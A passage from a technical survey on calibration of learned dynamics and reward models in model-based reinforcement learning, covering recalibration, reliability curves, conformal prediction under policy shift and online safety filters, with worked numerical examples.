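The real distance should therefore fall below the model's 10th percentile 10% of the time, and below its 90th percentile 90% of the time.

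Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If a drug always works for half of all patients and never for the other half, a model that gives every patient a 50% chance is calibrated. A model that gives 100% to the patients the drug works for and 0% to the rest is also calibrated, but it is sharper, meaning its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it depends on both calibration and sharpness. Lower is better, and the score is 0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Any such score splits exactly into a calibration term, a sharpness term and a constant, so two models with the same score can differ in calibration. Malik and colleagues argue that, for planning,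 it is much better for a model to be calibrated than sharp.

### How to build a reliability curve

Suppose a model predicts how far a robot will move, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The real distances vary around the predicted average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. For each of 200 held-out transitions, one calculates F(y), where y is the real distance, and then counts how many of these values lie at or below each of several thresholds:

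| Predicted probability p | Transitions with F(y) ≤ p | Observed frequency | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 0.26 | 0.0256 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 148 | 0.74 | 0.0256 |

The reliability curve plots the observed frequencies against the predicted ones, and for a calibrated model it is a straight diagonal. Here the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because more of the real distances are extreme than the model predicted. The range from the predicted 10th to 90th percentile should contain 80% of the real distances but contains only 48%. The observed and predicted frequencies match in the middle row, so checking only the average prediction would have missed the problem.

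The calibration loss is the sum of the squared differences, here 0.0712. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated model would have a loss of about 0.004 on 200 independent transitions.

### Correcting the probabilities

Malik and colleagues correct a miscalibrated model with a second, much smaller model called a recalibrator. Their procedure works with almost any agent that learns a probabilistic dynamics model:

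1. Run the agent in the real environment and add the new transitions to the dataset.
2. Split the dataset into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Fit the dynamics model to the training set.
4. Calculate F(y) for every transition in the calibration set, and fit an increasing function R that turns predicted probabilities into observed frequencies.
5. Plan with the corrected distribution R(F(y)), and return to step 1.

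The separate calibration set matters because a network can overfit its training data, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. The final reliability curve needs a third set because R could also overfit the calibration set.

In the robot example, R maps 0.9 to 0.74. The corrected 90th percentile is the distance at which R(F(y)) reaches 0.9. This distance is 2.56 cm above the average instead of 1.28 cm, so the correction doubles the spread, as it should.

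### What recalibration achieved in 2019

The first planning test used a simulated shop that orders perishable goods. Malik and colleagues trained a network on sales of the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador, from January 2014 to May 2016, and tested the agent on the following three months. Each day, the agent sampled 5,000 random order plans for the next five days, estimated their rewards in the model and carried out the first order of the plan with the highest estimate. The reward was minus the number of units that spoiled or that customers wanted but could not buy.

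| | Uncalibrated model | Recalibrated model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockouts, as a share of units shipped | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Waste, as a share of units shipped | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Reward | −20,506 | −16,793 | −25,516 |

The fixed rule kept the stock at 1.5 times the expected demand. Recalibration more than doubled the waste, but it prevented more stockouts than it added wasted units. A wasted unit and a missed sale cost the same, so the uncalibrated agent had been ordering too little. The rewards in the table imply an 18% improvement, although the paper's text gives 14%.

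Malik and colleagues also tested contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation, picks one option and gets an immediate reward. They used LinUCB, a deliberately optimistic algorithm that models reward as a linear function of the description and picks the option with the highest plausible reward. Recalibration made no difference on two synthetic tasks where rewards were linear. On four real datasets, where rewards probably were not linear, it raised the average total reward, for example from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest-cover data. Recalibration could correct the stated uncertainty but left the model linear, and both totals remained well below the best possible 1,200.

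The third test added a recalibrator to a version of the ensembles by Chua and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, the agent came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 real steps, roughly half as many as the uncalibrated version needed. It did at least as well as that version on two other control tasks. The plots show the highest reward reached so far, which hides any later decline. The test suggests that recalibration speeds up learning, but it did not measure over-optimism, because it did not compare imagined returns with real ones.

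The agents in the control experiments also collected new data after every trial, so each recalibration used recent behaviour. An offline agent can recalibrate only on the data it already has.

### A calibrated model with the wrong values

Malik and colleagues also prove a seemingly much stronger result, that in an environment with finitely many states, a policy's value under any calibrated model equals its true value. If this held for every policy, calibration would rule out over-optimism.

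The result is narrow because the paper's appendix defines calibration on the states and actions that the evaluated policy itself visits in the long run, and averages the value over those states. The theorem holds under these conditions because the share of time that the policy spends in each state stays constant in the long run. A calibrated model predicts each next state as often as it really occurs, on average over these steps. Imagined trajectories that start with the right shares therefore keep them, and their average reward is correct.

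Very poor models can meet this condition. A model could ignore the current state and the action, and draw each next state in proportion to how often the policy visits it in the long run. It would be calibrated and would give the policy the right average value, even though the imagined agent would jump around the maze at random.

The guarantee fails when the agent considers another policy. Suppose a log contains 500 attempts at a task with action A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and 500 with action B, which succeeds 10% of the time. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of success is calibrated on this log, because half of the attempts succeeded.

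| Policy | Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy, half A and half B | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 90% |
| Always B | 50% | 10% |

If success is worth 1, an agent choosing between B and a safe option worth 0.4 would choose B and earn 0.1 on average. Its over-optimism is 0.4, and it earns 0.3 less than the safe option would have given it.

Recalibration would change nothing here, because its only inputs are the model's predictions, which were always 0.5, and the outcomes, half of which were successes. The Brier score does show that a better model is possible, since this model scores 0.25 and one that gives the true probabilities scores 0.09. An agent has to tell its actions apart, which it can't do from an average probability, so the example counts against valuing calibration far above sharpness.

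A more demanding test is to draw a separate reliability curve for each action, or for each combination of action and type of state. In this log, the curves would show observed rates of 90% and 10% where the model predicted 50%. But each curve is based on less data, and actions missing from the log have no curve.

Malik and colleagues also note the opposite case, in which an uncalibrated model still ranks the actions correctly. If the model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, both probabilities would be wrong, but the agent would still correctly choose A.

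Tests on recorded actions can miss large errors in video models too. In *DreamTrue*, extra training on altered robot actions changed the standard image scores on recorded actions only slightly. But on 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos in which people saw an implausible interaction, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, fell from 48% to 6%.

### From single steps to trajectories and returns

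Suppose a robot's gripper works throughout half of all episodes and is broken throughout the rest, and the model's state does not include the gripper's condition. A model that gives every grasp a 50% chance of success is calibrated for single steps. If the robot tries three times, the model treats the attempts as independent and predicts at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The real probability is 50%. The expected number of successes is 1.5 in both cases, so the policy's estimated value is right if every success earns a reward but far too high if one success completes the task.

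One-step tests also use only real states as inputs, while in an imagined trajectory the model works from predicted states that may be unlike any in the test. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, therefore train one-step models on a weighted sum of their errors at several future steps. This improved average accuracy over those steps, but a model's predictions can be closer to the real states on average while its uncertainty estimates are still miscalibrated.

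Trajectories need separate reliability curves. One test is to start the model from a held-out recorded state, replay the recorded actions 100 times, and compare the real value of a state variable after, for example, ten steps with the 100 simulated values. Over many recordings, the real value should be below the tenth-lowest simulated value about 10% of the time. Repeating the test at one, five and twenty steps shows how far ahead the model stays calibrated.

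Returns need a further test because a return sums rewards over many steps and depends on how errors at different steps are correlated. One runs the policy in both the model and the real environment from the same starting states, then checks how often the real return falls within the middle 90% of the imagined returns. If the only outcomes are success and failure, one can instead group the starting states by predicted success rate and compare that rate with the actual one in each group. Each episode supplies only one data point, so the test needs many episodes. They must also be new episodes, run with the policy that training selected, because of the optimizer's curse.

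*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a video model over whole sequences. The model generates a video from the first frame and the full list of a robot's actions. For every small part of each frame, it also predicts the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. Mei and colleagues trained these probabilities with proper scoring rules and compared them with real recordings of a robot arm that the model had not seen. To measure the expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into bins and averaged the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. This error was low in all three versions of the method.

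The confidence scores were less useful for distinguishing accurate parts of the videos from inaccurate ones. Their correlation with error size was −0.37 in one version and −0.17 in another, where −1 would be perfect. Since most parts of the videos had small errors, a model could be nearly calibrated by giving high confidence almost everywhere. The test also treats each part of the image separately, so it does not give the probability that the robot completes its task. Mei and colleagues also collected 50 trajectories with unfamiliar objects, lighting and grippers, and report that confidence fell in the affected regions. But they say the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

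Judging success from a video adds another source of error, because the human or model judge can be wrong. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers then counted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This reduced the number of false successes, but a stricter threshold does not make the probability more accurate. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested its success classifier on simulator videos with known outcomes. The classifier recognised 268 of 276 successes and overestimated the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. *WorldGym* (2025) checked GPT-4o on real and simulated videos and found few false successes. The videos in both tests showed what had really happened, so a judge that passes such a test can still be misled by a model-generated video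 in which a failed grasp looks successful.

### A dynamics model that reports its own doubt

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* builds a measure of reliability into the dynamics model. It applies to agents such as DreamerV3, whose models describe the next latent state with several categorical variables. Normally the network turns its raw outputs directly into a probability for each category. The new method, LucidWM, first reads them as amounts of evidence. If S is the total evidence for one variable and W is a fixed constant, usually 2, the doubt is

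u = W / (W + S).

Suppose a variable has three categories, which followed a certain state and action 6, 2 and 0 times. The total evidence is 8, so the doubt is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. The predicted probabilities are 80% of the observed shares plus 20% of an even split, which gives about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. For a state and action that never occurred together, the doubt is 1 and each category gets a probability of one third. DreamerV3 always gives the even split a weight of 1%, which corresponds to 198 pieces of evidence for every transition, whether or not the agent has experienced it.

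A neural network does not keep such counts. Many different amounts of evidence lead to the same prediction, so training the model to predict well does not determine S. LucidWM therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls all evidence towards zero. Training on real transitions counteracts this pull where the agent has experience, and elsewhere the evidence should fall. The proof that this works treats each state-action pair separately, but pairs share parameters in a network, so an unfamiliar pair can still gain evidence from similar ones.

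The method converts the doubt at each step into a trust value and multiplies these values along each imagined trajectory. If doubt is 0.4 at steps 3 and 4 and minimal elsewhere, trust at each of those steps is about 0.61. The trajectory's trust therefore falls to 0.61² ≈ 0.37 by step 4 and stays there, even if later steps look familiar. This addresses the problem Berger and colleagues found, where ensemble disagreement returns to normal when an imagined trajectory drifts back to familiar states.

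During training, trust determines how far the agent relies on the imagined future. With τ for the trust in the next step, v for the estimated value of a state and λ for a constant such as 0.95, the target for the return from step t is

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λτ) v(s_{t+1}) + λτ R_{t+1}].

When trust is low, the target depends less on the later imagined rewards and more on the value estimate. In the example above, the weight of the full eight-step trajectory falls from 0.70 to 0.26.

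The trust weights are weaker than a penalty. The paper proves that, for a given policy, the value estimate converges to the policy's value in the dynamics model with or without them. If the model wrongly predicts a way through the maze wall, the reward behind it can therefore still enter the value estimate, and the weights change how quickly that happens. LucidWM is stricter when it chooses between imagined futures, because it then multiplies each reward by the trajectory's trust and adds nothing to replace the amount removed. This is pessimistic about distant rewards, but it also shrinks distant penalties.

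The paper validates doubt by checking whether it rises in the right places:

- **A changed maze:** Agents trained in a maze with one room sealed off, which the researchers then opened. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, doubt distinguished the new room from familiar ones with scores of 0.77 to 0.96 across four types of dynamics model. The entropy of the prediction, a common measure of uncertainty, scored 0.31 to 0.75.
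- **Falls:** Doubt crossed its alarm level before each of 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead. Entropy gave no warning of any of them. The count of falls does not show how often the alarm would go off without one.
- **Prediction errors:** Across ten runs on four control tasks, discarding the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust reduced the average error by 11%, when the comparison was between steps at the same depth. Entropy achieved 3.6%.

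These tests show that doubt is useful for ranking predictions, but none of them tests calibration. A doubt of 0.2 does not mean the prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong. During one training run, the error of one-step predictions fell to about 4% of its initial level, while doubt fell only by half, from 0.19 to 0.09. A calibration test would group imagined steps by doubt and count how often the error in each group exceeded a fixed limit, as Mei and colleagues did for video.

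Using trust improved several real results. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent that used it to choose between eight imagined futures at every step died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 4.08 without it. An agent trained with LucidWM reached an average return of 8 after 350,000 steps, while the standard agent needed 960,000. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this result comes from a single pair of runs. The study does not compare imagined returns with real ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from less over-optimism.

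### Whether reward models predict human choices

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward model's scores for two clips into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. One can test these probabilities on held-out pairs. Among pairs where the model gives one clip a 70% chance of being preferred, people should choose that clip 70% of the time.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that the order of the clips can distort this test. Suppose a calibrated model gives the first clip a probability of 0.7 in 100 pairs, and people choose it in 70 of them. Preference datasets often store the chosen clip first. The model then gives the first clip 0.7 in 70 pairs and 0.3 in the other 30, but the first clip is the chosen one in all 100. The calibration error is then 0.42 instead of 0. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders.

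A preference dataset that keeps only the majority's choice hides disagreement between people. If six viewers out of ten prefer a clip, the right probability is 0.6, but the dataset records a certain win. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated judges to predict the share of annotators who prefer each option. One of its two methods trains on the average of several labels per pair. The other needs only one label per pair, because it rewards the judge with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

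Calibration of this kind also depends on the scale of the rewards. If one clip scores 1 point more than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 0.73. Doubling all rewards raises this to 0.88 without changing how policies rank. Errors in scale are easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) uses half of the test data to fit two numbers that stretch and shift the score differences of a language reward model, and reports a calibration error of 2.8% on the other half. Stretching the differences does not help if the reward model scores the wrong clip higher.

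There is little evidence from human labels on trajectories. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty from 60 labels on recorded clips. Their method, which tracks a probability distribution over a small set of the network's parameter combinations, had the lowest calibration error on a simulated walking task and the second-lowest Brier score. But a program had drawn the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the formula was guaranteed to fit how they were generated. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the choices well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, which their method does not represent.

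In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how a reward model's calibration changed on unfamiliar text. Given pairs of English summaries, the model picked the preferred one 72% of the time and had a calibration error of 14.5%. After machine translation into French, Spanish or German, accuracy fell to 66% and calibration error rose to 20%. When they replaced, inserted or deleted a moderate number of random words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When the text was mostly nonsense, confidence fell too and calibration was good again.

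If reward models for trajectories behave in the same way, the greatest risk comes from imagined clips that are slightly wrong, such as one where a person walks normally but passes through a wall, and clips that dissolve into a jumble of colours would do less harm. This is only an analogy, because translated summaries and imagined trajectories are very different kinds of data.

No study appears to have measured directly whether a reward model's probabilities match human choices equally well on real and imagined trajectories. Rahtz and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues both collected human labels on imagined clips, but they judged their reward models mainly by how the resulting agents behaved. A direct test would hold out labelled pairs of real clips and of imagined clips, and plot a reliability curve for each. The imagined pairs would need to include clips from the final policy, because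 training has pushed up the rewards of those clips.

Checking calibration on the imagined pairs does not reveal errors in the raters' own judgments. In the robot study by Xu and colleagues, raters often judged imagined videos successful although the same actions had failed on the real arm. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would be well calibrated to the raters but would repeat their errors. Detecting these errors requires comparing the judgments with what the actions do in the real environment.

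## Tests of calibration after the policy changes

Suppose a robot arm's dynamics model gives prediction ranges that contain the real outcome for 95% of slow movements but only 45% of fast ones. The policy that collected the data moved fast in 10% of steps, so coverage on the logged data is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If a new policy moves fast in 90% of steps, coverage falls to 50%. The model and the arm are the same, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of movements, as in the log with two actions, where a prediction of 50% was right for the mixture but wrong for each action.

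The mix of states a controller visits seldom changes by chance. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a controller visits states because the model predicted they would be useful, and that this selection can make ordinary calibration fail.

### Prediction sets from ten recorded errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's past errors into prediction sets with a stated coverage. It works with any model and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version:

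1. Set aside n real transitions that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one by the model's error, such as the distance between the predicted and the real position.
3. Choose a coverage 1 − α. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new step, the prediction set contains every outcome within q of the prediction.

Suppose the calibration set has ten movements. Eight are slow, with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8 cm, and two are fast, with errors of 2 and 3 cm. For 70% coverage, 11 × 0.7 = 7.7, which rounds up to k = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest error, 0.8 cm.

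If the next movement comes from the same policy, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the order, so it has an 8/11 (73%) chance of being among the eight smallest, which meets the target. This assumes that the recorded movements and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The 73% is also an average over all movements and does not hold for fast ones alone. Both recorded fast errors were well above 0.8 cm.

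Now suppose a new policy moves fast in 80% of steps instead of 20%. Fast movements are four times as common as before and slow ones a quarter as common, so Tibshirani and colleagues would give the recorded errors weights of 4 and 0.25. The new movement gets a weight too. Its error is still unknown, so the method counts it as infinitely large. If the new movement is fast, the weights add up to 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 + 4 = 14:

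| Error | Movement | Cumulative share, old policy | Cumulative share, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 cm | Seven slow | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 cm | Slow | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 2 cm | Fast | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 3 cm | Fast | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | The new movement | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted share first reaches 70% at 3 cm, so q rises from 0.8 to 3 cm. For 80% coverage, the weighted share would reach the target only in the last row, so the prediction set would include every possible position. That set is valid but useless, because two fast movements provide too little data on a policy that mostly moves fast.

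A common measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², with both sums over the recorded transitions. Here it is 10²/32.5 ≈ 3.1, so the ten weighted errors provide about as much information as three unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% prediction sets covered 90.2% of test data with the same mix of conditions, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, although it varied more across random splits of the data.

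### How to find the weights for a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply this correction to a dynamics model that stays fixed while the policy changes. The weight of a state s and action a is

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)],

where d(s) is how often a policy visits the state and π(a | s) is the probability that it then takes the action. If the new policy visits a state in 6% of steps instead of 2%, and takes an action there with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the weight is 3 × 4 = 12.

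The action ratio is easy to calculate when both policies' action probabilities are known, but the state ratio depends on how often the new policy visits each state. One can estimate the whole weight by training a classifier on equal numbers of state-action pairs from the two policies. If the classifier gives a pair a probability h of coming from the new policy, the estimated weight is h/(1 − h). For the fast movements above, h would be 0.8 and the weight 4.

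The classifier does not need to know what happened after each action, but in practice a robot that takes a real step also records its outcome. Anyone who has run the new policy long enough to estimate its state visits can therefore calibrate directly on the new errors, and the weights mainly help by making the older transitions usable too. Imagined trajectories could supply the states without a real run, but the dynamics model's errors would then affect the weights.

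Estimated weights can be badly wrong for other reasons. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrected such weights on D4RL datasets and reduced the average error in estimated policy values from 2.99 to 0.71.

Using the wrong weights amounts to calibrating for a slightly different policy. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage is still at least 1 − α minus the share of probability that the weights misplace. If the new policy moves fast in 80% of steps but the weights imply 70%, that share is 0.1, so a 90% set is guaranteed coverage of at least 80%. A further bound limits the drop in coverage based on how far the classifier's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

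### Coverage on reweighted robot data

The experiment used 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a real robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. A frozen, publicly released model predicted features of the next camera image from two earlier frames and the arm's movement. The score was the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and real features.

Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by the size of the movement. They then drew small movements more often to represent the old policy and large ones more often to represent the new policy. Larger movements tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Each run used 500 draws for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and the table averages 50 runs with a target of 90%:

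| Strength of shift | Ordinary sets | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the learned weights restored coverage by making the error limit 36% larger than that of the ordinary sets. Capping the weights at 5 (clipping) stopped a few transitions from dominating and raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125. But the clipped weights correspond to a policy that makes fewer large movements than the new one, so the share of misplaced probability rose from 0.9% to 18.7% and coverage fell to 83.8%.

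The guarantee based on misplaced probability was 89.1% for the unclipped weights, close to the observed 90.9%, but calculating that guarantee exactly requires the true weights. The guarantee based on the classifier's loss was only 66.5%.

The experiment shows that a different mix of real transitions can sharply reduce coverage and that good weights can restore it. It is a weaker test of deploying a new policy, because no new policy ran on the robot. The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions. At least 308 of the 500 calibration draws were therefore repeats, and an effective sample size of 73 overstates the independent evidence.

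The classifier's task was also easy. Its only input was the size of the movement, and Mittal and Gupta created the shift in exactly the form that their type of classifier can represent. Weights that depend on camera images and all seven dimensions of the arm's movement would probably be harder to learn.

### Steps that nobody recorded

The weights are defined only if the old policy could have taken every action the new policy takes. In the maze, the policy that exploits the model walks west into the wall. If the old policy never did this, π_old is 0 and computing the weight would mean dividing by zero.

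A classifier would still return a number, which Mittal and Gupta keep between 0.05 and 0.95. The weight can therefore be at most 19, but there is no recorded collision to apply it to. All the recorded errors come from other steps, such as those across open floor, where the model is accurate. With several hundred of these errors, the prediction set at the wall could be small and exclude the true outcome. If a policy spends 30% of its steps in places without data, any weights on the old data misplace at least 30% of the probability, so the coverage guarantee for a 90% set is at most 60%.

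Prediction sets can also meet their coverage target while missing the one error that makes a plan fail. Suppose a policy that exploits model errors plans 20 steps to the goal, and the model is wrong only about the step that goes through a wall. The prediction sets cover 95% of the planned steps, which exceeds a 90% target, but the agent never reaches the goal because the wall blocks it.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) lets a controller temporarily leave the recorded region. The method gives more weight to recorded errors at states and actions close to the planned ones. Its bound on the lost coverage grows with the distance to the nearest recorded data and assumes that errors change gradually from place to place. The maze wall breaks that assumption, because the model can be perfect in one cell and completely wrong about the next.

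One test of the method used a simulated car that drove outside its training region. The errors at first fell outside the prediction sets, then gradually fell back inside as the car added its own real transitions to the calibration data. Coverage recovered faster with fewer initial calibration points, probably because each new transition then had more weight. Real data can therefore restore coverage, but the prediction sets are unreliable during the car's first steps in an unfamiliar region.

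### Choosing a policy by its prediction sets

Using the calibration data to choose the policy creates a further problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe. This favours candidates whose risk is underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse, and invalidates the usual guarantee.

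Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. With a limit of 4, an action that the safe policy takes 5% of the time can have a probability of at most 20%. The method tries lower limits first, and accepts a limit only if the estimated risk plus a margin stays within the user's tolerance for that limit and every lower one tried.

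Clipping in the robot experiment made the weights wrong because it changed them without changing the policy. The limit here changes the policy itself, so the small weights are correct. However, the agent cannot use an excellent action that the safe policy never takes. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning and molecule design but not on dynamics models.

### Repeating the check as the policy improves

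A calibration result applies to a particular policy, so one has to repeat the check as training changes that policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends revalidating a model's confidence after policy updates.

The weights indicate which new data would help most. In the ten-point example, the two fast movements carry 80% of the recorded weight. Adding eight more fast movements and recalculating the weights would raise the effective sample size from 3.1 to 14.5, while adding eight slow ones would leave it at 3.1. The weights can't reveal steps missing from the old data, because only recorded transitions have weights, but a classifier output close to 1 can. Those steps need real trials, starting with the ones that the policy's predicted return depends on.

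*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) builds such repeated checks into planning. In its example, a car moves among pedestrians who react to how it drives. The car runs its current plan several times, and the method uses the recordings to set an error limit for the pedestrians' predicted paths. Before changing the plan, the method adds to this limit the most that the change could shift a pedestrian's path. If the measured limit is 0.8 m and the shift could be up to 0.2 m, the new plan has to allow for an error of 1 m.

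This keeps the guarantee valid between checks, but it requires known limits on how strongly pedestrians react. The formula also requires at least 150 real trajectories at every update to keep the failure rate within 10% with 95% confidence.

Checking less often takes less work but leaves the error limits out of date for longer. *C-GRPO* (2026) recalibrates its thresholds at intervals during policy training and derives a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square root of the interval. Checking four times as often would halve that bound but take four times as much work.

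### From single steps to whole trajectories

Sets that each contain the real state 90% of the time can still miss it at least once in most trajectories. If misses were independent, all 15 sets in a 15-step trajectory would contain the real state only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of the time. The simplest way to get 90% coverage of the whole trajectory is to divide the permitted 10% miss rate equally among the steps. Each set must then have 1 − 0.1/15 ≈ 99.3% coverage, which requires at least 149 calibration transitions even without a policy shift.

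*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gets tighter limits by scoring whole trajectories. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use one such score, the largest error at any step. Each trajectory then gives only one score, however many steps it has.

Weighting for a new policy is also harder over several steps. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) points out that standard weighting requires the states in the new trajectory, but someone predicting a return knows only the starting state.

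*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) shows how much calibration can change with the length of a prediction. Singh tested the released model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which simulates a four-legged robot and penalises ensemble disagreement. Over 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors fell within it, compared with the 68% expected if it were a calibrated standard deviation of a normal distribution.

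One cause is that all five networks received the same averaged prediction as input at each step, so the differences between their predictions did not accumulate the way the errors did. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

The disagreement was 6.6 times too small at one step and 31 times too small at 100, so a single multiplier cannot correct it. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Close to the expected 68% of errors then fell within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%. Retrained models did worse on episodes they had never seen, meeting the calibration criterion in only 72 of 180 checks.

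The released data contain 10,000 steps but only ten episodes, and Singh argues for counting episodes rather than steps because steps within an episode are not exchangeable. The study did not train a policy, so it does not show how well the multipliers would work after a policy change.

### Checks while the robot is running

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, updates the prediction sets after every real step. With a target miss rate α and a step size λ, the working miss rate changes as follows:

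α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the next set. A hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when there are four hits for every miss. However the policy or the environment changes, the observed miss rate is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000. This is an average over time, so the misses could still cluster in the most dangerous moments.

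A prediction ten steps ahead can be scored only ten steps later. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, handle this delay by keeping a separate error limit for each step of the horizon and updating the limits in turn. In a simulated flight through wind, their limits covered the real disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. A comparison method covered it 50% of the time, and its quadcopter crashed. When they stopped the dynamics model from learning in flight, coverage was still 94%, but the limits were too wide for the quadcopter to pass through a narrow gap. The scenario allowed only five seconds of flight, which is little evidence for a long-run guarantee.

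*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive sets in a safety filter that can take control from the robot's policy. At each step, the filter compares the predicted state with the one it infers from the camera. It then assumes the worst state within the current error limit and intervenes if that state is too dangerous.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it travel 50% faster than in the training data. Ensemble disagreement barely changed, and a filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also failed, because its warning signal compares a value estimate with a target computed from the same value function. The observed prediction error rose sharply in the slippery area, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

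They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received delayed camera images, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival method. These tests changed the environment or the image timing but kept the robot's original policy.

The filter itself causes a policy shift whenever it takes over. Cao and Bansal cap the error limit using a set of calibration trajectories, and acknowledge that their guarantee can fail if those trajectories contain no recovery actions. An online check also needs a real outcome to compare with each prediction, so it cannot detect model exploitation while a policy is still training on imagined trajectories.

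## Trials on robots and software agents trained in learned simulators

Researchers now train policies for real robot arms on imagined trajectories. These policies are usually vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and output the arm's next movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations, which seldom include mistakes, so the policies often can't recover after a slip. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery, but it may need thousands of attempts, and a person has to reset the objects after each one. A dynamics model that generates video lets the policy make these attempts without a robot or a person.

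### How a robot policy trains in generated video

The methods below differ in detail but share most of these steps:

1. Record real trials of the imitation-trained policy, including failures.
2. Train a dynamics model on these recordings to generate the next few video frames from recent frames and the arm's movements. Train a success detector, a reward model that outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure.
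3. Give the policy recorded frames as a starting point. It outputs a short sequence of movements, often eight, and the dynamics model generates the frames that follow.
4. Let the policy choose its next movements from the generated frames, and continue until the trial ends.
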